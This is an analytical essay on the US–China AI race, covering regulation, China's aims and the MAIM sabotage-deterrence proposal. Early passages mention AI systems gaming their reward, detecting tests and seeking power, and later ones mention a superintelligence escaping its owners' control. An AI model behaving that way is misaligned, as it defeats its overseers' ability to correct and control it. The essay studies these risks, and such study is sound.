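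Rendall and colleagues explain why control might fail. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it, but the reward only roughly matches what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence about a system's goals, because different goals can produce the same behaviour and frontier models can often detect tests. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

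The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the United States could beat China but lose its own democracy, which the race was meant to protect. Superintelligence would give the company, project leader or security agency that controlled it the same advantage over other Americans that it gave the United States over China, making a coup much easier. Engineers might be able to build a system that refused unconstitutional orders, as soldiers are supposed to refuse illegal ones. But somebody would have to decide which orders it should refuse, and a hurried, secret project leaves little room for the public to take part in that decision.

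A country benefits from winning the race only if it avoids war, loss of control over AI and a seizure of power at home. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, and the risks were independent, its chance of avoiding all three would be about 51%. The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows why a government that finds each risk tolerable may still be wrong to accept all three.

Rendall and colleagues also list war and loss of control, but they put first the possibility that the United States loses the race. If China is not yet trying to reach superintelligence first, the fair comparison for an American victory is a future in which neither country tries. Supporters of racing tend to compare it with a Chinese victory instead. An American sprint could also push China into the competition that Americans fear.

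### Why a safe system would not be enough

Many people who favour speed reply that better AI will help researchers solve alignment. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts that this may be partly true. Researchers learn more from studying capable models than weak ones, and capable models may do some of the research themselves. But the paper lists five routes to catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Alignment deals directly with only one, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The others are misuse by whoever controls an obedient system, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power as competing organisations rely on AI for more and more decisions.

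Solving those four problems requires laws, treaties and institutions. These take time to build however good the AI is, partly because a faster model cannot make legislators trust a foreign government.

Racing also makes some safety research less useful. Much of this research consists of tests of whether a model has become too dangerous to develop further or release. The results help only if the developer can act on them, which is hard for a laboratory that believes it would lose everything by stopping for three months.

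Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race would bring dominance. They point out that very advanced AI might dominate today's AI without dominating a system that is only slightly worse. If AI at level 30 can overpower AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29, the winner needs an enormous lead, which rivals can prevent by stealing the model, training on its outputs or sabotaging the data centre. An intelligence explosion might produce such a lead anyway, but control would also be hardest to keep then, and a country that loses control of its AI has no advantage over anyone.

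This point is hard to reconcile with the argument about war. If AI cannot bring dominance, China has less reason to bomb a data centre to prevent it. Critics of racing cannot fully rely on both arguments for the same future, but they can apply each to a different one. Racing is very dangerous if superintelligence would bring dominance, and there is much less to gain from it if superintelligence would not. The worst case for everyone would be if superintelligence could not bring dominance but both governments believed it could.

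### What giving up regulation buys

Most American officials who talk about winning want a general lead in technology and are not proposing a secret superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence. Their argument therefore does not address the more common claim that the United States must avoid regulating AI or China will overtake it.

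In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up oversight now because they value each extra month of speed above any risk that oversight would remove. Abiri thinks this makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On a public leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, though the gap between any two models is bound to be small when both score near the maximum.

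The gap has not kept shrinking since then. The 2026 index put it at 2.7%, and China is still roughly three to seven months behind, depending on the measure. The difference in spending has grown. Abiri puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of about 12 to one, and the newer ratio is 23 to one. Abiri's picture of a collapsing lead is therefore out of date, but his argument depends on the lead being a matter of months, and it still is.

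Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, so a short lead does not refute him. Abiri grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. The disagreement is then about what a government could do with that time, which past leaderboard scores cannot settle.

Abiri's evidence that regulation causes little delay comes mostly from other industries. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision obtained authorisation 40% faster than usual. The median review time for a new drug in America fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases are good evidence that a well-run review is quicker than a badly run one, but they do not show that it is quicker than having no review, which is what the opponents of regulation want.

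One of Abiri's Chinese examples is more telling, though it supports both sides of the argument. To rebut the idea that Chinese companies develop AI without rules, he notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months, which is nearly the whole of the average American lead. Later Chinese models passed within weeks, once companies knew what documents to submit, so the delay depends heavily on how the review works. It also matters whether the review holds up release or training. A company waiting for permission to release one model can keep training the next, so it loses sales rather than its place at the frontier.

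Abiri is most convincing about harms that already exist. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices. Labels that record where an image came from, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm, would make such deception harder, and abandoning them would not slow China. American rules on developers would have limited effect, because a foreign propagandist can use an open-weight Chinese model instead. But rules on platforms would still affect what Americans see, whichever model produced it.

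### Which steps need superintelligence to be near

Some of these arguments could hold even if others fail. A race could lead to war even if nobody ever builds superintelligence, as long as leaders believe that a rival is about to. Leaders who think it is 30 years away have little reason to risk a war now, and they have decades to negotiate.

Of the dangers of racing, loss of control depends most on the technology. If alignment turns out to be easy, that danger mostly disappears, but the dangers of war and of a domestic seizure of power get worse. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner is more frightening to other countries than one that might turn against its owner, and more useful to someone planning a coup. Optimism about alignment therefore doesn't answer the other two arguments against racing.

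The strength of the arguments for and against racing depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. If it is far off, researchers have longer to learn how to control it, and a country loses little by delaying a few months. That makes it easy to accept the case against hurrying, but also the reply that hurrying does little harm. If it is near, both the dangers and the pressure not to fall behind are greater.

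Parts of the case against racing hold however AI develops. A safety test is useless to a developer who cannot act on the result, even if the only danger is that a model helps criminals break into banks. Thieves can already steal models from laboratories. Abiri's case for rules on synthetic images would be just as strong if AI stopped improving. These points give governments reasons for some regulation without relying on a forecast, though they do not prove that a race to superintelligence would be a disaster.

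### If only one side holds back

The best reply to these arguments is that a country controls only its own actions and cannot decide alone whether there is a race. If China continues while the United States holds back, most of the danger remains and China gets the benefits of winning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the problem as a game and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table gives one government's payoffs at each stage, then the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before holding back is the government's better choice.

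| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | never better |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | never better |
| Doubt that winning brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | never better |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above 1/3 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | above 1/9 |

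Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the fractions are illustrations and only their order matters. Given that order, making a mutual race more dangerous does not change what a government should do, and neither does doubting the prize, at least by as much as they doubt it. Restraint becomes the better choice only when a government prefers it to racing alone. Game theorists call the result a trust dilemma, the situation Jervis described in which reassurance can prevent a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise think that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

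A government that takes the dangers at home seriously will prefer mutual restraint to racing while its rival holds back, because a country with no competitor can still lose control of its AI or suffer a coup. If the US government trusts its engineers and constitution to prevent those outcomes, it will most prefer to race alone, and it won't stop however much it trusts China.

Holding back alone scores zero at every stage, so the reply has force even on the critics' own numbers. In an example from Katzke and Futerman that strengthens the reply, an American government thinks there is a 10% chance that its superintelligence would escape control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds the system, exposing humanity to the 10% risk.

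They answer that the 20% is not fixed. If an agreement with inspections brought it below 10%, the same government would hold back. The example also leaves out other dangers of an American project, such as war or a coup. If these added more than ten percentage points to the project's risk, the decision would reverse even if China's 20% did not change.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think no real government is in that position, because a rival is more likely to race when it sees others racing. In 2025 they saw little sign that a race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing their models' weights. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought it "far from clear" that the US and China were racing,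 and noted that the US had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales.

American restraint would slow China only if Chinese decisions respond to American ones. Chinese companies also compete with one another, and might continue for commercial reasons whatever Washington did. But restraint is less risky for the country that is ahead, because it can reverse course. With a seven-month lead, the United States could wait for signs of a Chinese crash programme and start again before China caught up, if it noticed in time. Katzke and Futerman think such a programme would be very hard to hide. Estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ fifteenfold, which suggests that the United States might detect a programme more easily than it could measure its size.

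A country can also do some useful things without waiting for its rival. Rendall and colleagues recommend publishing methods for keeping AI under control, because no government benefits when another loses control of its systems. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research may be riskier, since a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an army. But it reduces the danger of losing control of AI even if the other side keeps racing.

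## The case that China is pursuing different goals

The arguments for and against racing both depend on what China would do if the United States slowed down. Supporters of an American lead expect China to keep working towards superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks they have misread China. In the 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win".

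The fiction in the essay's title is that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues quote the essay's conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the two countries are rivals in AI, and that AI might one day let the leader keep its lead for good, but thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

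### American companies and the story of a race

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on how technology companies spread the idea of an AI race with China. One of the four drew on it for an article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an early example from 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

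Companies have since used the argument against regulation of AI itself. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for comments on its 2025 AI plan, OpenAI cited China to support every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data.

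Companies have also used the story of a US–China AI race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic argues that the Chinese threat calls for strict limits on chip sales, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia makes the chips and Anthropic competes against Chinese models trained on them. But a company can be right about something it profits from, so we can't infer what China is doing from the companies' motives.

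Competition among American companies is another possible explanation for their speed. A company that falls behind can lose customers, staff and investors to an American rival, whatever happens in China. If this rivalry is the main reason they hurry, they should not slow down when Chinese models fall further behind, as they would if fear of China set the pace.

The two explanations can both be true, since companies may hurry because of domestic competition and the government may let them because it fears China. China's goals partly determine whether Washington could safely slow all the companies down.

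### What Beijing plans and pays for

China's main AI policy, AI Plus, is a programme to spread AI through the economy. It follows the model of Internet Plus, a 2015 programme that did the same for the internet. According to Transformer, the AI Plus blueprint does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit the country to a particular one.

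The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests software with many uses more than a machine as capable as a human. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on spreading AI widely within China in ways they can monitor and steer.

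In June, Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, argued that China's economic advantage lies in having more factories, more kinds of industry and business owners who watch their costs, and "was never about building the largest model" (Asia Times, 2026). If AI raises a factory's share of defect-free output by one percentage point, the owner sees the profit at once. Zhu expects the firms that install such systems and retrain the workers to earn more than the firms that build the models.

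Lu Chuanying of Tongji University contrasts the two countries' approaches in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Lu calls the American path "model-centric", with a few large companies concentrating money and compute on better models in pursuit of AGI. China's is a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state builds computing networks, opens up settings where AI can be used and lets several technical approaches develop. Lu thinks the American path is more likely to produce quick breakthroughs but could lock the country into one technique. He considers the Chinese path steadier but harder to coordinate, and says nobody can predict when its breakthroughs will come.

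Spending is consistent with this view. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts American firms' spending on AI in 2025 at $490 billion. The largest Chinese state commitment that Amadori and colleagues cite is the state-owned Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI and robotics over five years. That averages $28 billion a year, less than 6% of the American figure. This comparison understates China's spending, because it sets one state programme against the spending of all American firms. But Chinese developers also have little money by American standards. Zhipu, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion by May 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

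The Chinese government's conduct may be better evidence of its goals than its written statements. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, and they are spread across many companies. A state that wanted to reach superintelligence first would probably gather those chips into one project, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. China also encourages its companies to publish their models' weights. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, written for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke expect that support to continue because it wins China goodwill and attracts developers from around the world. A government that saw these models as the key to dominating its rivals would be unlikely to let companies give them away.

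The main objection is that China may be competing on price and use because it cannot buy enough chips to compete on size. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes developers' interest in "other axes of progress" both to such constraints and to Beijing's policy. If scarcity is the main reason, China might change course once it had the chips. But China emphasised practical use before chips were scarce. Internet Plus came seven years before the American controls, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that AI Plus closely matches how the Communist Party imagined AI six years earlier.

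### How Chinese writers describe the rivalry

Chinese writers do talk of an AI race, which complicates the claim that the idea is American. A July 2026 commentary in Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, said the race was moving to narrower fronts as "knocking China out becomes less feasible". It described the United States as trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible, and China as wanting to develop in its own way and have a fair say in the rules. Such a race is about standing and self-reliance, and could happen without anyone wanting superintelligence.

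Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses the security dilemma to argue against American policy. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) says that Washington used to treat AI as a general-purpose technology and now treats it as a matter of national security. Many Chinese see the American-led system of rules and alliances as a club that excludes them, and believe that talk of security hides an intention to contain China's development. Xiao cites Herz for the conclusion that countries that stop cooperating out of fear often make everyone less secure.

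Xiao adds in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race encourages officials to see even precautions as hostile. For example, American officials present chip controls as a defence against Chinese military power, while Chinese officials see them as an attack on their economy. When China responds by stockpiling chips and building its own, Americans can take this as proof that the controls were needed.

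The order of events supports part of this charge. The United States imposed its main controls in October 2022, when there was little sign of a Chinese push for AGI. But in 2017 China's government had set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Transformer dates American fears of losing a race to that plan. Each country can therefore say that the other started the race, a dispute that Herz's theory predicts but gives no way to settle.

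Chinese scholars who write in English for foreign readers also have a reason to present their country as restrained, as does a party newspaper. Their essays are good evidence of how China explains itself, but plans and budgets are better evidence of what it intends, because officials have to carry them out.

### Evidence on the other side

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, do say they want AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the eventual goal. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, that Chinese developers had also taken up the idea of self-improving AI. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump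 on superintelligence*.

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. The distinction matters because the argument for a decisive advantage depends on AI going far beyond human ability. A company that expects its systems to stop near the human level can pursue AGI for ordinary profit. But self-improvement is the usual explanation of how AGI would lead to superintelligence, so a company working on self-improvement might quickly come to take superintelligence seriously.

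The party may be changing its mind too. The Wire China article reported that most influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. But in November 2026 the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning may reflect only the journal's view, and the *Qiushi* article did not call for slower development. Leaders who believed the warning might want either to prevent an intelligence explosion or to make sure that China had the first one.

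Travel restrictions are a more concrete sign. In early 2025, officials reportedly warned AI leaders to avoid the United States, fearing that they would reveal secrets or that Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. By August 2026, the government had stopped senior AI engineers from going abroad amid fears that Western companies would poach them, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). New rules that took effect on 15 September bar citizens from leaving if officials consider them a possible threat to technology security, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Two weeks later, the Slovenian magazine Monitor said in *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) that leading specialists, their spouses and their children needed Beijing's permission even for short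 private trips.

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum counted researchers' freedom to move between countries as a sign that no race had begun. Restrictions on that movement have clearly weakened this evidence. But the restrictions could still have a commercial purpose, since losing its best engineers to a foreign competitor hurts a company whether or not anyone is building superintelligence.

China's armed forces are also adopting AI as fast as they can. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for "intelligentization", meaning the use of AI throughout the military, from logistics and training to command and weapons. China wants largely modern forces by 2035 and a world-class military by mid-century. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, the scholar Qi Haotian writes that China and the United States each see the other as their main competitor in this field and that neither will accept looking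 weak. Beijing officially says it does not seek an AI arms race, but Qi thinks the two countries could still "win the race but lose security". Qi also doubts that their rivalry is only a security dilemma, because both want to use AI to change the balance in their favour.

Qi's account is good evidence of a military competition, but an army can use AI to choose targets or manage supplies without any plan for superintelligence. The account does weaken a broader claim that some readers might take from Ó hÉigeartaigh's title, that China is interested only in factories and economic growth.

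### The missile gap

Ó hÉigeartaigh is alleging threat inflation, which means exaggerating a foreign danger, sincerely or not. The best-known case is the "missile gap" of about 1960. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to America. The next year American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force favoured high estimates because it wanted more missiles of its own, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

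The missile gap was in America's favour. After the first successful spy-satellite flight in August 1960, analysts could look for launch sites across the Soviet Union, and by September 1961 they had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four, while the United States had several dozen. The Kennedy administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

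Citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, Rendall and colleagues compare AI to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain from confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Technology companies know more than officials about AI, and some would gain from subsidies, military contracts or lighter rules.

The missile gap is an imperfect comparison for AI. The Soviet Union was trying to build long-range missiles, and the argument was over how many it had. With AI, much of the argument is over what China wants, which satellite photographs can't show. Governments also sometimes underestimate their rivals. In September 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks before that estimate. Because intelligence can be wrong in either direction, the missile gap is a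 reason to check claims about China, not to assume they are false.

### Can a mistaken belief start a race?

The American belief in a missile gap was false, but it had consequences. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was, and a year later Soviet missiles were in Cuba. Historians still debate Khrushchev's motives, but repairing the imbalance was probably one of them. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It had other reasons to build them, so the false alarm does not fully explain the buildup.

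Jervis's kind of game shows how the same thing could happen with AI. With the first set of payoffs given earlier, a government holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of American restraint at 70%, and so would hold back, but American officials put the chance of Chinese restraint at 40%, and so race. Seeing this, Chinese leaders lower their estimate to 20% and race as well. American officials then conclude that they were right to doubt China's restraint.

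China will join a race for superintelligence only if its leaders think superintelligence is worth pursuing. If they regard it as a fantasy, an American sprint towards it will look like a waste of money, and they can keep putting AI into factories. But American politicians and company heads keep saying that whoever wins will dominate the world. If Chinese leaders come to believe them, they may decide that they must not lose.

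Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that as long as one government thinks superintelligence is close and the other thinks it is a fantasy, each may badly misjudge how the other will react. Deterrence worked in the Cold War partly because both sides understood what nuclear weapons could do.

Some of this may already be happening. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls drive a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. That escalation would be over chips and trade, and could happen even if neither side cared about superintelligence. An anecdote in Transformer is a closer example. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

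### What would show that China is racing

Evidence is useful here only if it is much more likely to appear when China is racing than when it is not. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a crash programme to build superintelligence. Travel limits on AI staff might be 90% likely with such a programme and 60% likely without one, because governments restrict travel for other reasons too. Learning of the limits should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 27%. Pooling several companies' chips for a single secret project might be 80% likely with a crash programme and 5% likely without one. Learning of that should raise the estimate from 20% to 80%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why some signs deserve much more attention than others.

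Besides pooled chips, a few other changes would be hard to explain unless China were racing. The government might order companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models. Leading researchers might stop publishing papers and attending conferences. Officials might take chips from companies that serve paying customers and use those chips for training, which would sacrifice the economic growth that AI Plus is supposed to bring. A national plan with a date and a budget for superintelligence would be the clearest sign, although a government that wanted secrecy would not publish one. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

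By the same tests, the American government is not clearly racing to superintelligence either. It has loosened limits on chip sales to China, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". American companies fit the description better than either government. They say openly that they want AGI, keep their best models' weights secret, and spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

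China could still reach superintelligence even if its government never set out to. If Chinese companies keep within a few months of the American frontier for commercial reasons, one of them might overtake the United States during a long American pause, and the Chinese government could then take control of its model. Evidence about Beijing's aims is therefore more useful for judging whether China would start a crash programme than whether it would catch up if the United States stopped.

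## The case for deterrence, and its alternative of mutual restraint

If either government did start a crash programme to build superintelligence and gain sole control of it, the other might try to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this prospect could keep both from starting, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

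### Sabotage as a deterrent

One of Katzke and Futerman's arguments against racing to build superintelligence is that it gives a rival a motive to attack the project. The fear that developers will lose control of the system adds to that motive, because a system that escaped its American owners could threaten China too. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the same motive will deter states from starting such a project, since there is little point if a rival will probably wreck it.

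Under the deterrence proposal, ordinary AI development would continue. The main aim is to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own instead of assisting people. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs working this way at once. Such a recursion could set off an intelligence explosion and turn a short lead into an enormous one.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder of escalation. A government would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building and how far it had got. It could then turn to covert sabotage, for example by having an insider or a hacker spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks come next, perhaps on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes on the data centres themselves. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated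 to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want to make the threat of these attacks predictable, so that a government can back down at a low rung, but they do not advocate the attacks themselves.

For the same reason, they want the two governments to discuss in advance what would provoke a response, and to build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. They also want governments to leave their own AI projects open to sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that protecting these projects is impractical for now anyway. The largest data centres give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and a developer that spent heavily on defence would fall behind its competitors.

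### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that a nuclear attack is pointless if the victim can still destroy the attacker afterwards. Under that doctrine, a country may own any number of missiles and faces retaliation only if it launches some, whereas under MAIM it can be attacked for research that has not yet hurt anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force is a closer comparison.

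Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, thinks the difference is fatal. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Missile submarines hidden at sea made both countries safer because they left nothing to gain from a surprise attack. Hidden data centres would have the opposite effect under MAIM, which works only while a first strike can succeed.

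*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney find four of them missing from MAIM: a clear red line, visible attacks, a known attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful, because nobody knows whether the means of retaliation would survive an attack, whether retaliation would succeed, or whether AI would stay under its owner's control as a warhead does.

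Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it should not have to pass tests designed for retaliation. A government can fear that its next project will be sabotaged without knowing who ruined the last one. That is a fair answer about the harm sabotage does, but it does not show that the lower rungs of the ladder would work as warnings. If a laboratory blames a failed training run on a software bug, nobody has been warned. The lower rungs can persuade a government to back down only if it realises that a rival is climbing them.

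### A threshold that both sides can see

Any deterrent needs a threshold that the deterring side can observe. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the research institute MIRI, tests MAIM against a checklist of requirements for deterrence and finds this the weakest point. AI takes over research gradually, so there may never be a clear point at which a rival can say that a recursion has begun. Developers can also make a model more capable after training it, in ways they did not foresee. By the time a recursion is obvious, it may be nearly too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

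Satellite images can show how many data centres a country has, but not whether its algorithms have improved. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing power than they expected. American analysts could also make the opposite mistake, if they saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and thought it was a crash programme.

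Even a small error rate becomes serious if both governments watch each other for years. Suppose each assesses the other four times a year, with a 2% chance each time of wrongly seeing a bid for dominance. Over five years they make 40 assessments, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%. The 2% is invented, and a government would probably check an alarm before acting on it, but there might not be time to check during a real recursion.

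Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But there the uncertainty is about how much damage is too much, and the damage itself would be obvious, whereas a rival may not know that a recursion has happened.

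MIRI proposes setting the threshold earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute in one place, because foreign governments could observe both more easily. But a rule strict enough to prevent a recursion would also prevent much of the AI development that MAIM is supposed to allow.

### An attack that works

Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong, so they may lose only some progress to covert interference. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Missiles would do more damage to each target, but there are many targets. RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the first major critique of MAIM, examined the proposal within days of its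 publication. Summarising their objections, Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to an easier target, the supply chain for AI chips, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years.

A delay might be enough for some purposes. With an American lead of about seven months, an attack that delayed American developers by six would leave the two countries nearly level. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that the gap between the countries is what matters, and even counts stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap. Sabotage is much easier if that is all it has to do. But both countries could still go on to build superintelligence, so sabotage of this kind does little to reduce the danger of losing control of it.

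Sabotage could also become routine. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly while both projects continued at a slower pace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result with a simple game. The two countries' economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Neither case is a success for deterrence, which works only if the threat of sabotage makes sabotage unnecessary.

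Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. That explains why supporters of MAIM do not want the best possible defences. But a laboratory that China can easily sabotage is also one from which others can steal, which makes it harder to achieve another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

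### A threat that the other side believes

For MAIM to work, China would have to convince the United States that it was willing to attack despite the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But if it deters China from attacking the American power grid, it might also deter China from attacking American data centres, and MAIM would fail. Chinese leaders could reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war.

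Deterrence also goes against custom, because bombing a data centre in another country would be an extraordinary response to training a large model, which is a normal business activity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war.

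Governments will grasp those stakes only if the stakes are real, or at least look real. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI could not give a country much confidence that it could destroy every enemy submarine and mobile launcher in one strike. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could add decoys or cut its weapons off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. If Chinese leaders agree with Fearon, they have little reason to risk a war over a data centre. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the same collection that they might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first and then copy it. Sabotage would then destroy what they hoped to copy.

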